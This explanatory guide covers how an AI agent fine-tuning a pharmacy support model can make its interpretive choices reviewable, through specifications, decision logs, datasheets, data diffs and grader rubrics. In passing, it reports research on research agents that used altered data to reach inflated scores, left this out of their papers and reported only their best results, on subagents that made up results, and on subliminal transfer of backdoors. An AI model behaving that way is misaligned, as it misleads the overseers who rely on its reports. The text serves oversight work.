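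The first three accepted versions have a less obvious problem because they turn a duty into a prohibition. An answer about spreadsheets can easily avoid promoting torture but can hardly oppose it, so readers may agree more because the rule requires less. The same process could change the pharmacy's rule 1 from "names the harm" to "does not encourage dangerous combinations". Every reader would then pass "Best to skip the wine until you've finished the tablets", and the specification's score would improve even though its meaning had changed from reading A to reading B. The operator therefore needs to approve rewordings as well as the first draft.

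### Conflicts and gaps in published specifications

Two rules can each be clear and still conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts by generating over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut costs by 50%. Twelve models answered the requests, and the researchers scored how strongly each answer favoured either value.

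They then had three models judge answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. The majority of judges found a problem with all five answers on 0.7% of requests where the five models had answered similarly, and on 9.7% of requests where the answers differed most. If very different answers all seem to break the rules, there may be no answer that follows the rules. One recurring conflict was between assuming users have good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous.

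The tests also revealed gaps in the specification. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. All the answers complied with the specification, which provided no basis for preferring the more helpful ones. The judges also had trouble with the text, and any two of them agreed on only 68–77% of answers. In one case, they disagreed on whether an educational example of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer, much like a dispute about the pharmacy's warnings.

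However, a model's behaviour is only indirect evidence about a document. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that models may differ because of their training or ability, and that nobody will notice a flaw if all the models resolve it the same way. They instead checked the Model Spec's text by splitting it into 405 rules, grouping related rules and asking a language model to find conflicts. The model could report a conflict only if it described a situation in which both rules applied, no answer satisfied both, and the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict.

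The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five, at $11.12 per confirmed conflict. In one, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only code. One rule requires the model to leave the rest of the code unchanged, while another requires code that runs. Xie and colleagues compared only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec already states which level takes priority. The pharmacy's line about priority removes conflicts in the same way. The pharmacy's four rules make only six pairs, compared with over 80,000 for the Model Spec's 405 rules, so the agent can check them all.

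### Does a specification only move the ambiguity?

A sceptic could conclude from this evidence that writing a specification moves the ambiguity from the instruction to the specification. The pharmacy's specification replaces "preachy" and "responsible" with "seriously harm" and "habits", which are also open to interpretation. If careful readers still disagree about what OpenAI's much longer document means, four rules written by an agent are unlikely to do better.

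People can measure and repair ambiguity once it is written down. Dong and colleagues ask a range of people, or models simulating them, whether a text permits and whether it prohibits each of several cases. A case judged permitted with average probability *x* scores 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 for full agreement and 1 for an even split. Scores from simulated readers correlated with human disagreement in the one domain where the researchers compared them. Asking a model directly to rate a text's ambiguity failed on texts that sounded decisive but divided readers. The pharmacy's agent should therefore test how readers apply its rules to customer questions, not merely ask a model whether the rules are clear.

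*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* describes how to use such a test to fix the document. Several models apply the document to real conversations. When they disagree, the AI traces the disagreement to a section and drafts a correction for a person to review. If the models disagree about drowsiness from hay-fever tablets, the pharmacy's agent could send that question to the head of support and add her answer as a fourth borderline case.

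The reply works for ambiguities that divide the test readers. It doesn't help with a misreading that they all share, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements don't necessarily match what the rule's author intended. Removing ambiguity too readily is also risky. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an insurance dispute about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". A model's answer can present one contestable reading as fact and push the others aside. If the pharmacy's agent decides for itself that drowsiness isn't serious, it makes the rule clearer but has also made another choice of interpretation. It should send the operator each correction with the question that prompted it.

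### Whether the data followed the specification

An approved specification records what the agent was supposed to train for, but not whether the data follows it. The pharmacy's agent could write rule 1 faithfully, generate good answers, and then delete the warnings with a careless phrase filter, and the specification would look the same. It can also be unclear which version of a specification was used. Xie and colleagues note that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. An agent can avoid that uncertainty by storing the exact approved text with the dataset, but someone still has to check the examples.

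Training on data that follows every rule can also have effects that the rules' wording doesn't suggest. Liu and colleagues measured how far training on each of 49 values moved a model towards or away from the others. They tested whether values with similar descriptions had similar effects and found a correlation of only 0.05. A method that compared the model's internal activity as it processed answers for and against each value reached 0.45. The software that compared the descriptions is a crude substitute for a human reader, so the head of support might predict the effects better. But a rule against moralising gives her little basis for knowing whether a model trained on it will also warn customers less often.

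## Keeping a log of decisions during the run

The head of support's approval covers only the choices the agent had noticed by then. Once the run starts, the agent will meet questions the four rules don't answer, such as whether the drowsiness caused by some hay-fever tablets counts as serious harm. It could send her each one, but many won't be worth an hour's wait. When the agent decides for itself, it can add an entry to a decision log, a running record of each choice, its alternatives and the reason the agent gave.

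### What belongs in an entry

*TRACE* (Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite, 2026) proposes a format for recording work that researchers delegate to AI agents. For each piece of work, the team keeps the instruction in the person's own words, the inputs, the important choices and the reasons for them, and the resulting file versions.

Fine-tuning calls for two more fields. The agent should list the readings it considered, because the operator can't judge a reason without knowing what the agent rejected. It should also explain how to reverse the choice, because deleting examples from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Here are two entries that the pharmacy's agent might write about the same decision:

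| Field | Adequate entry | Entry that only sounds adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rule 1: "If what the customer asks about could seriously harm them, the answer names the harm." | Make the model less preachy but still responsible. |
| Readings considered | Drowsiness is (a) never serious, (b) serious if the customer mentions driving, (c) always serious. | Several levels of caution. |
| Reading chosen | (b) | A balanced level of caution. |
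| Stated reason | A drowsy driver can kill someone, but a warning in every hay-fever answer would make the model sound preachy again. | Best reflects the operator's goals and keeps quality high. |
| Files affected | Version 4 of the prompt that generates answers, and 180 of the 5,000 training examples (list attached). | Training data. |
| How to reverse it | Before training, rewrite the 180 answers (10 minutes). After training, rewrite them and retrain from the original model (3 hours). | Can adjust if needed. |

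The head of support may disagree with the first entry. Plenty of customers drive without mentioning it, so she might want the warning in every answer. But she can see what the agent decided, and she can have the 180 answers changed before training starts. The second entry doesn't show her which reading the agent chose, because it would be just as true if the agent had chosen (a) or (c). The agent should rewrite any entry that would still be accurate under one of the rejected readings.

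The agent needs to log only its choices about what the instructions mean. The learning rate can stay in the training script, where an engineer can find it.

An entry that nobody has answered doesn't count as approved. In TRACE-OS, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite's software for keeping these records, work stays marked as unaccepted until a researcher, or someone or something the researcher has authorised, accepts it. A correction also stays open until someone checks that it worked. If the head of support chose (c), the agent would have to confirm that the new answers mention drowsiness, not just note that it had changed the prompt. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have used the software in their own projects and in workshops, but they haven't yet tested whether it improves research.

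### Three ways to produce a log

The agent can log its decisions as it works, the software that runs the agent can record every command and file change, or someone can reconstruct the decisions afterwards from whatever files remain. Suppose the pharmacy's agent makes its decision about drowsiness and also runs the carelessly written phrase filter described earlier, which removes safety warnings.

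| What the operator wants to know | Written during the work | Captured automatically | Reconstructed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent decided about drowsiness | Yes | Only as changes to a prompt and 180 answers | Probably, from the prompt and the answers |
| Which other readings it considered | Yes | Only if it wrote them down somewhere | Only readings that seem likely |
| Why it chose this one | The reason it gave at the time | Only if it wrote one down somewhere | A reason that fits the result |
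| That the filter deleted safety warnings | Not if the agent didn't notice | Yes, if someone compares the files | Yes, if the deleted examples still exist |

The agent's log can't include choices that the agent didn't recognise as choices. The agent may also leave out some that it did recognise, and how often this happens remains to be measured.

Automatic capture has the opposite weakness. It can record a choice without the reason for it. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite illustrate this with an invented doctoral student who asks an agent to sort household incomes into brackets. The agent starts the top bracket at 150,000, and months later a coauthor asks why, because the cut-off determines which households count as high-income. The script still contains the number, but the reason is lost unless the student remembers it. Automatic capture also copies whatever data the job processes. For the pharmacy,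 this could include customers' messages about their medicines, so someone has to decide who may read the record and how long to keep it.

Written log entries and captured file changes work best together. If each entry names the version of the files it affected, a reviewer can look for captured changes that alter the model's behaviour but have no entry, since these are likely to be decisions the agent didn't report. Reconstructing decisions afterwards is a fallback for jobs where nobody kept either record.

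### Why the record should date from the time of the choice

Scientific journals have a similar problem with disclosure. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, argues that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped. AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, and Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work so that other people can check those choices.

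Current disclosure rules fit this description. Two medical journals, JCI and JCI Insight, now require every published paper to state which AI tools its authors used and for what tasks (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*). Authors could comply by writing that they used a model for data analysis. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions about method the researchers had accepted, revised or rejected. A fine-tuning report stating that "an AI agent prepared the training data" would be similarly accurate, but the head of support would learn nothing about drowsiness from it.

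The agent has to record its decisions early because the reasons for them may be lost later. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* notes that researchers who use AI informally at many stages may not be able to reconstruct exactly how they used it. Agents can have the same problem. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the software condenses earlier work into a summary, which may leave out the reason for a choice. If the head of support asks the next day why only drivers get a warning, the agent can read the prompt and the examples and come up with a reason that fits them, whether or not it had that reason at the time.

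If a log entry is reliably dated before a result, the agent can't have fitted the reason in that entry to the result. To keep the dates reliable, the software should add the time to each entry, and the agent should be able to add entries but not change old ones. Reliable dates don't stop an agent from making up a reason when it writes the entry.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues against detailed reporting, saying that demanding but vague disclosure rules have made research less transparent because fear, ambiguity and effort have led researchers to hide their use of AI. Fear and effort matter less for an agent, which has no career to protect and can write an entry in seconds. Ambiguity is still a problem, because an agent told to "log important decisions" has to interpret "important". The operator should therefore specify the stages at which the agent must write an entry.

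### What two research agents left out of their papers

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, compared what AI research agents did with what they wrote up. They tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Each system had to train a model to find a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test questions wrong answers, so even a model that learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%.

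The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. The code and logs showed that in these four runs it had used only part of the supplied data or had generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. In one of them, the log included an explanation that new data would make training or prototyping faster. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers mentioned the change of data, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too.

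Shah later presented the work at a conference. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he said that the agents had run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome, and that finding the misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing". The paper's evidence of this selective reporting is less direct. Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use a scoring step to choose one to take forward. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidates each, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and ran the scoring step again.

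Researchers are supposed to keep test scores for a final check, so the reversal shouldn't have affected the choice. But Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%. The AI Scientist v2 dropped from 82.0% to 31.5%, and in 49.0% of trials it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results, which it had never chosen before. Someone who reads only the resulting paper sees the chosen candidate's score and can't tell that it was the highest of five.

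The pharmacy's agent could do the same when it chooses a checkpoint, so the log should list every checkpoint it tested and its results, including how often each one left out a safety warning.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the extra records help a reviewer. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check projects for particular flaws. For each type of flaw, they used 200 projects, half of which had it. With the paper alone, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. For selective reporting, the share of flawed projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%. Across all four types of flaw, it still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the flaw in question.

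Those figures may be too optimistic, because the researchers planted some of the flaws and edited the logs to match, so there was always a trace to find. The logs were also complete records of each run, not entries about choices, so the result supports automatic capture more than it supports asking agents to write entries. Still, the reason about faster prototyping could be known only because the agent had written it down.

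Newer agents may also report their work more honestly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days on each of two research questions from unpublished papers. They read the raw model calls and all the code the agent had saved, and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments. It tended to drop its more marketable claims and report negative results instead.

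### Agents need somewhere to write

An agent may notice a choice but have nowhere to mention it. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) gave agents two conflicting instructions of equal standing, one from stored notes about the user and one from a developer's written procedure. In one scenario, the notes showed that the user's software always went to an older server, the procedure required a newer one, and the user asked only to "initiate the deployment process". The agent's only tool took a server address as input. Pandey ran 52 such scenarios on three models, varying the order of the instructions and sometimes adding a rule about which should take priority, for a total of 1,383 completed runs.

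In 887 of the runs, the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and in 876 of those (98.8%) it wrote nothing besides the tool call, which had a field for the address but none for an explanation. Across all runs, agents named the conflict or justified their choice in 5.1%, stopped to ask in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in 89.0%.

Having nowhere to write doesn't fully explain why agents didn't mention the conflict. They wrote some text in 506 runs and still didn't mention it in 70% of those. Pandey identified mentions by looking for particular kinds of wording, so the true percentage may be somewhat lower.

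The rule about which instruction should win also made GPT-OSS-20B, almost the only model that stopped to ask, do so less often. Without the rule, it asked in 31 of the 79 runs in which it wrote text, compared with 11 of 53 with the rule. The line in the pharmacy's specification that gives rule 1 priority could likewise lead the agent to settle more conflicts as the head of support wanted but tell her about fewer of them. The agent should log these conflicts even when the specification resolves them, because she may not have foreseen them.

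All three models were open, and the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, is much less capable than today's leading agents. Pandey cautions that frontier models may behave differently. Each run also tested only a single response, whereas a fine-tuning agent works for hours and usually writes a closing message. On PostTrainBench, Gemini 3 Pro described its workaround with the conversation template in its closing message.

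Even so, an agent does seem to need a place to write down a choice when it acts on that choice. For example, the tool that starts a training run could require a log entry, or a statement that no new choice came up, alongside the name of the dataset. Pandey didn't test such a field, and an agent could fill it with entries like the second one in the pharmacy's table. But the operator could at least see that the entry was uninformative and ask about it before the run used ten hours.

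### Keeping the log going on a long job

Agents can lose track of instructions on long jobs, including an instruction to keep a decision log. Kirgis and colleagues call this instruction drift. Their two agents acknowledged early on the rules for how long to explore ideas before settling on an approach, but later ignored them. One agent planned to explore for 36–48 hours and stopped after five. Both finished papers exceeded the length limits, and only one agent used the paid review that the researchers had told both to get.

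Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents lost track of important instructions as the software condensed earlier parts of the work. A software bug also forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of what it had built up each time. The agents could keep a research log throughout, so having a log available wasn't enough to prevent drift.

The pharmacy's run is much shorter, but its agent could still write a dozen careful entries while planning and then none while filtering the data and picking a checkpoint. The head of support would have no way to tell whether the agent had made no choices in the later stages or had stopped recording them.

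The software can reduce this risk by prompting the agent for a log entry at fixed points: when the agent finishes its plan, approves the dataset, writes a grader, starts training and selects a checkpoint. The entry after planning matters because the agent may already have settled on an interpretation by then. Luo and colleagues offered Agent Laboratory two equally valid measures of success and varied the order in which they were listed. With one of the two orders, it used only the first measure listed in all 20 runs, and the logs showed that it had made this choice in its initial plan. The software can also repeat the logging rule during the run. In a further experiment, Kirgis and colleagues put most of the instructions for GPT-5.6 Sol in a single file that it reread on every turn.

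An agent that delegates work to a second agent, or subagent, should also check what the subagent reports. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent made up or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five because it had been instructed to double-check. If a subagent writes the pharmacy's hay-fever answers, it should also write the entry about drowsiness, since it made the choice. The main agent should then compare that entry with the 180 answers before adding it to the log.

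## Documenting the training data and showing samples of it

The decision log lets the head of support check 180 hay-fever answers, but the pharmacy's dataset contains 4,820 other examples. To judge those, she needs a description of how the agent made the dataset and a sample of it to read. The description alone isn't enough, because a line such as "all answers follow the four rules" would only be the agent's opinion of its own work.

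### What the standard forms cover

Machine-learning researchers already have standard forms for documenting datasets and models. A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and possible biases. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reproduces part of the template, which includes questions about why the dataset was created, who funded it, and whether there are obvious tasks it shouldn't be used for. Model cards, introduced in 2019, summarise a trained model's intended use, performance and limitations. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), data cards followed in 2022 and paid more attention to where data came from and how representative it is.

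These forms suit data that people gathered from somewhere. If an agent made the data, the honest answer to "How did you collect it?" is "A language model wrote it", which reveals none of the agent's choices. Those are in the generator prompt (the text that told the model what to write) and in the filters that removed some of the results. A useful datasheet for the pharmacy would therefore look more like this:

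| Question | The agent's answer |
|---|---|
| Where did the customer questions come from? | A model invented 57 for each of 100 topics (list attached). |
| What wrote the answers? | The support model's own base model, with the four rules as its standing instructions (full text attached). |
| What did the filters remove? | A phrase filter deleted 400 of the 5,700 answers. A second model rejected another 300 as poor. |
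| What was in the deleted answers? | 120 of the 400 named a danger. All 700 removed answers are in a separate file. |
| What is the data unsuitable for? | Questions about children's doses, which no example covers. |

The fourth answer would alert the head of support to the careless phrase filter. It might also alert the agent, which has to look through the deleted answers to count the ones that named a danger. The documentation needs to include the full generator prompt because a summary such as "prompted to be brief and responsible" has the same ambiguity as the original instruction.

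### How much people and models fill in

Most public documentation falls well short of this. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) studied 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. They used software that gathers the information on each model's page and scores its completeness out of 100. The average was 54.31, but this overstates how much is documented, because every record got full marks for required fields such as a serial number, and the lowest score was 46.6. The average for the fields that describe the model's training, limits and risks was 19.51%. Only 39% of the models had a declared dataset. The software checks whether a field has content, so these figures don't measure its accuracy.

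People who document models and datasets fill in technical details most readily. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% of 100 model cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% covered uses the model wasn't meant for. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found data cards more complete than model cards, mainly because of their technical descriptions. Limitations and privacy got much less space. An agent that learned to write documentation from such examples could easily describe the file format in detail and leave out how it interpreted "preachy".

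Language models can write these documents themselves, with mixed results. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 popular models from the files and papers in their repositories. A jury of other language models, whose verdicts nobody confirmed by hand, judged 26 of the cards (54%) correct throughout and found one wrong section in most of the rest. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and another 23% were guesses presented as fact.

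The generated cards left the training dataset blank for 17 of the 48 models, compared with three of the human-written cards. They more often described how developers had prepared the data, leaving this blank for seven models, compared with 20 of the human-written cards.

Unlike the model that Toma and colleagues tested, the pharmacy's agent made the dataset and still has the scripts. A program can paste in the generator prompt and count the deleted examples, which would prevent many of the mismatches. The agent would then only need to write the explanations.

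### What EU law requires of a fine-tuner

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, but most fine-tuning falls outside these duties. The European Commission interpreted the duties in its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data.

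artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold as a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risk. The pharmacy is nowhere near it. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Going through 5,000 examples of 300 tokens three times, with a model of four billion weights, takes about 10¹⁷ calculations. That is some 300,000 times below the lower threshold.

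A company above the threshold would have to use the Commission's template for the public summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on that template describes three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and relevant data processing. Synthetic data counts as a source. A company that doesn't publish the summary can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others use their legal rights, and it doesn't show whether an agent understood its operator, so the head of support will get the datasheet above only if she asks for it.

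### Comparing two versions of the data

A data diff sets two versions of the same examples side by side. The agent can answer the same questions under two readings of a rule, or compare the dataset before and after a change. For the drowsiness decision, the agent kept reading (b), under which only customers who mention driving get a warning. It could show the head of support how the data would differ under reading (c), under which everyone gets one:

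| Customer's question | Reading (b), in the dataset | Reading (c) |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I take a hay-fever tablet with breakfast?" | "Yes, with or without food." | "Yes, with or without food. It can make you drowsy, so don't drive if it does." |
| "How much is a pack of 30?" | "It's £4.50." | "It's £4.50. The tablets can make you drowsy, so don't drive if they do." |
| "Can I take one before I drive to work?" | "Not until you know how it affects you. It can make you drowsy at the wheel." | The same |

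The first row supports (c), and the second supports (b). An agent that showed her only the second row could persuade her to accept its choice without writing anything false. The agent should therefore include the rows that count most against its choice, or let the software pick rows at random.

Showing one answer from each side can also mislead, because a model's answers to the same question vary. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports conversations with people who compare sets of model outputs. Some needed a handful of outputs to judge how they varied, others needed hundreds, and they had no agreed measure of how similar two texts were. For a specific feature, such as a warning, the agent can avoid the problem by giving a count: "The warning appears in 0 of 10 answers under (b) and 10 of 10 under (c)."

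A filter deletes answers without changing any, so a diff of the dataset before and after the phrase filter has gaps on one side. The agent can list what used to be there, grouped by the phrase that triggered the deletion. Under "you should not", the head of support might find these two:

> "You should not be drinking on a weeknight anyway."

> "You should not drink with this painkiller. Together they can stop your breathing."

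She wanted the first one gone. The second follows rule 1 of the specification she approved.

### How many examples to read

Nobody at the pharmacy will read all 5,000 examples. If a share *p* of them has some flaw, the chance that *n* random examples include none of the flawed ones is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 answers (1%) fail to name a danger they should have named. A random sample of 200 has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of missing all of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the head of support needs a sample of 299, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. If the flaw appeared in only one example in a thousand, the head of support would need a sample of 2,995.

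She also has to notice the flaw, and a missing sentence is easy to overlook. If she notices only half of the flawed answers she reads, the effective share falls to 0.5%, and she needs 598 examples instead of 299.

She can do better with the same effort by taking a few examples from each topic. The pharmacy's data covers 100 topics with about 50 examples each, so two from each topic also makes 200. The advantage depends on how the 50 flawed answers are distributed:

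| Where the 50 flawed answers are | Chance that 200 random examples miss them all | Chance that two per topic miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 50 topics | 13% | 13% |
| Half of the answers in two topics | 13% | 6% |
| All the answers in one topic | 13% | 0% |

Flaws that come from misreading a rule probably cluster, since the generator will tend to repeat the mistake on similar questions. But they may cluster by something other than topic. If the generator drops the warning whenever a customer sounds annoyed, the flawed answers could be spread over all 100 topics, and the agent would need to group the examples by the customer's tone.

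Neither method helps with examples that are no longer in the dataset. If the head of support read all 5,000 remaining answers, she might wonder why so few warnings were left, but she wouldn't see any of the deleted answers. Reading a random sample of the deleted answers is much quicker. The phrase filter removed 400 answers, of which 120 (30%) named a danger, so the chance that a random sample of ten contains none of those is about 3% (0.7¹⁰).

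The software should draw all these samples, because an agent that selects its own examples will tend to choose good ones, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

### Describing the difference in words

A language model can also read both collections and describe how they differ. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 samples from two collections and had it propose descriptions such as "is military-related". A second model then checked how often each description held in a larger set. On 54 tasks, a mid-sized GPT-3 matched the human description 7% of the time without extra training, and 61% with training and checking. The largest version reached 76%. Today's models are far more capable, but the checking step is still useful because it counts how many samples fit a proposed description.

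A newer method examines the activity inside a model as it processes text. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of dogs. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features each text activated. They then looked for features that were much more common in one dataset than in another.

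The test used film descriptions of different genres and answers written in different tones, whose differences were already known. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the known difference, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for something related. The average scores were 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. Some labels were indirect, such as "Q/A transition points in educational content", a top feature for an "organised" tone, which an operator would struggle to interpret. Using language models alone to compare the outputs of different AI models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

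The features were also good at finding rare patterns. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The feature method recovered the combinations, while a language model given the same 1,000 texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. The hidden texts were again 1% of the total, and a random sample of 200 completely misses a pattern that rare 13% of the time.

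They also found a pattern of this kind in real post-training data. In the data for Tulu 3, an open model, the phrase "I hope it is correct" was associated with maths prompts in a particular format, and the finished model had learned to produce the phrase in response to that format. The pharmacy's data could have a similar quirk with worse effects, for example if warnings appeared only in answers to customers who mentioned a doctor.

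The most useful comparison for the head of support is probably between the answers the agent kept and those it deleted. A single line such as "Names a danger: 12% of kept answers, 30% of deleted answers" would show her that the filter was removing the wrong things.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the data works only if whatever the model will learn is visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used much the same procedure:

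1. A teacher model gets standing instructions to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A student model, which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. It never sees the teacher's instructions.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

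A student model trained on number lists from a cat-loving teacher often says "cat", but how often depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 such lists. The student said "cat" 3% of the time when they retrained every weight, and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible set of added weights. Some agents strongly prefer to train added weights, as GPT-5.3 Codex did on PostTrainBench.

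Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect is a by-product of training added weights looks too strong. They based it on finding that the effect peaked at a medium number of added weights and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. Feng and colleagues dispute the claim because, when they tuned the learning rate separately for each number of added weights, the effect fell steadily as that number grew. With far more data, they also found the effect in fully retrained models. Nief and colleagues did show that the effect can be fragile. In one set-up, the student of a wolf-loving teacher model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same standing instructions as in training, but in 13.0% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

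Cloud and colleagues argued that the teacher and student must share a starting model. Training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how closely the starting models must match. They trained many students on a teacher's number lists and compared them with control students trained on lists from an unbiased model. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favoured animal, among students that beat every control.

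| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

So transfer can happen without a shared starting model, but it is much weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's instructions push its internal activity in a certain direction, and a student that shifts the same way gets better at predicting the teacher's numbers. Part of that direction is specific to the model, so the shift helps a different model less.

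Most of the results from Tang and colleagues come from very small models without instruction training. The advantage of a shared model also disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. An agent that writes example answers isn't using that method, so the table better reflects its situation.

A preference for cats is harmless, but other traits can transfer in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of better letter counting, a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack in an agentic task, though the results were sensitive to details of the set-up.

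Number lists also differ greatly from customer support data. Feng and colleagues describe two related effects in data that is closer to it. In the first, a teacher with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. A filter and a language model told what to look for remove every suspicious answer, but training on the rest still passes the preference to a student, even a student from another model family. Later work found subtle traces in the remaining answers, which people and models could often identify by reading them. In the second effect, a program selects pairs from an existing preference dataset, favouring those in which a biased instruction would make a model lean more towards the answer marked as preferred. Students trained on these pairs can pick up the bias, so a datasheet should also record what data the agent selected from and how.

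The pharmacy's set-up resembles the original experiment because the generator is the support model's own base model, and it writes under standing instructions that the support model never sees in training. Suppose the agent had added a careless line to those instructions, such as "Customers hate warnings." Some of that attitude might pass to the support model even through answers about late parcels. No published test seems to cover a trait like this one, so the size of the risk is unknown. The agent can reduce it by using an unrelated model to write the answers, and the datasheet should name the model used and give the instructions in full. If the trait passes anyway, the head of support won't find it by reading the parcel answers, so someone will have to compare the trained model's behaviour with the base model's.

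## Interpretation inside grader prompts and rubrics

According to the pharmacy's datasheet, a second model, the grader, rejected 300 answers as poor. The agent wrote the grader's prompt, which defined "poor". The head of support approved four rules, but the grader can apply them only if the agent copies them into the prompt. If the prompt contains a different reading of her instruction, the training follows that reading.

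### From a rubric to a score

A grader prompt usually contains the customer's question, an answer and a rubric. Each criterion in the rubric has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. The grader decides whether each criterion holds, and a program combines the verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

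*R* = (Σ₊ *wₖgₖ* + Σ₋ |*wₖ*|(1 − *gₖ*)) / Σ |*wₖ*|

Here *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *gₖ* is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum gives points for each desirable criterion (positive weight) that holds, and the second gives points for each undesirable one (negative weight) that doesn't. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a maths answer against the known solution is the simplest case, with a single criterion of weight 1.

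An agent can use a grader's score to discard training examples below a cutoff, reward the target model's answers in reinforcement learning, or choose which checkpoint to deliver.

### Two rubrics, two winners

Here are two rubrics that an agent could plausibly write for "less preachy but still responsible":

| Criterion | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Names the harm | +5 | not included |
| Advises against an unsafe choice | not included | +4 |
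| Comments on the customer's habits or motives | −3 | −3 |
| Warns for more than two short sentences | −2 | not included |
| Uses alarming language or needless caveats | not included | −3 |

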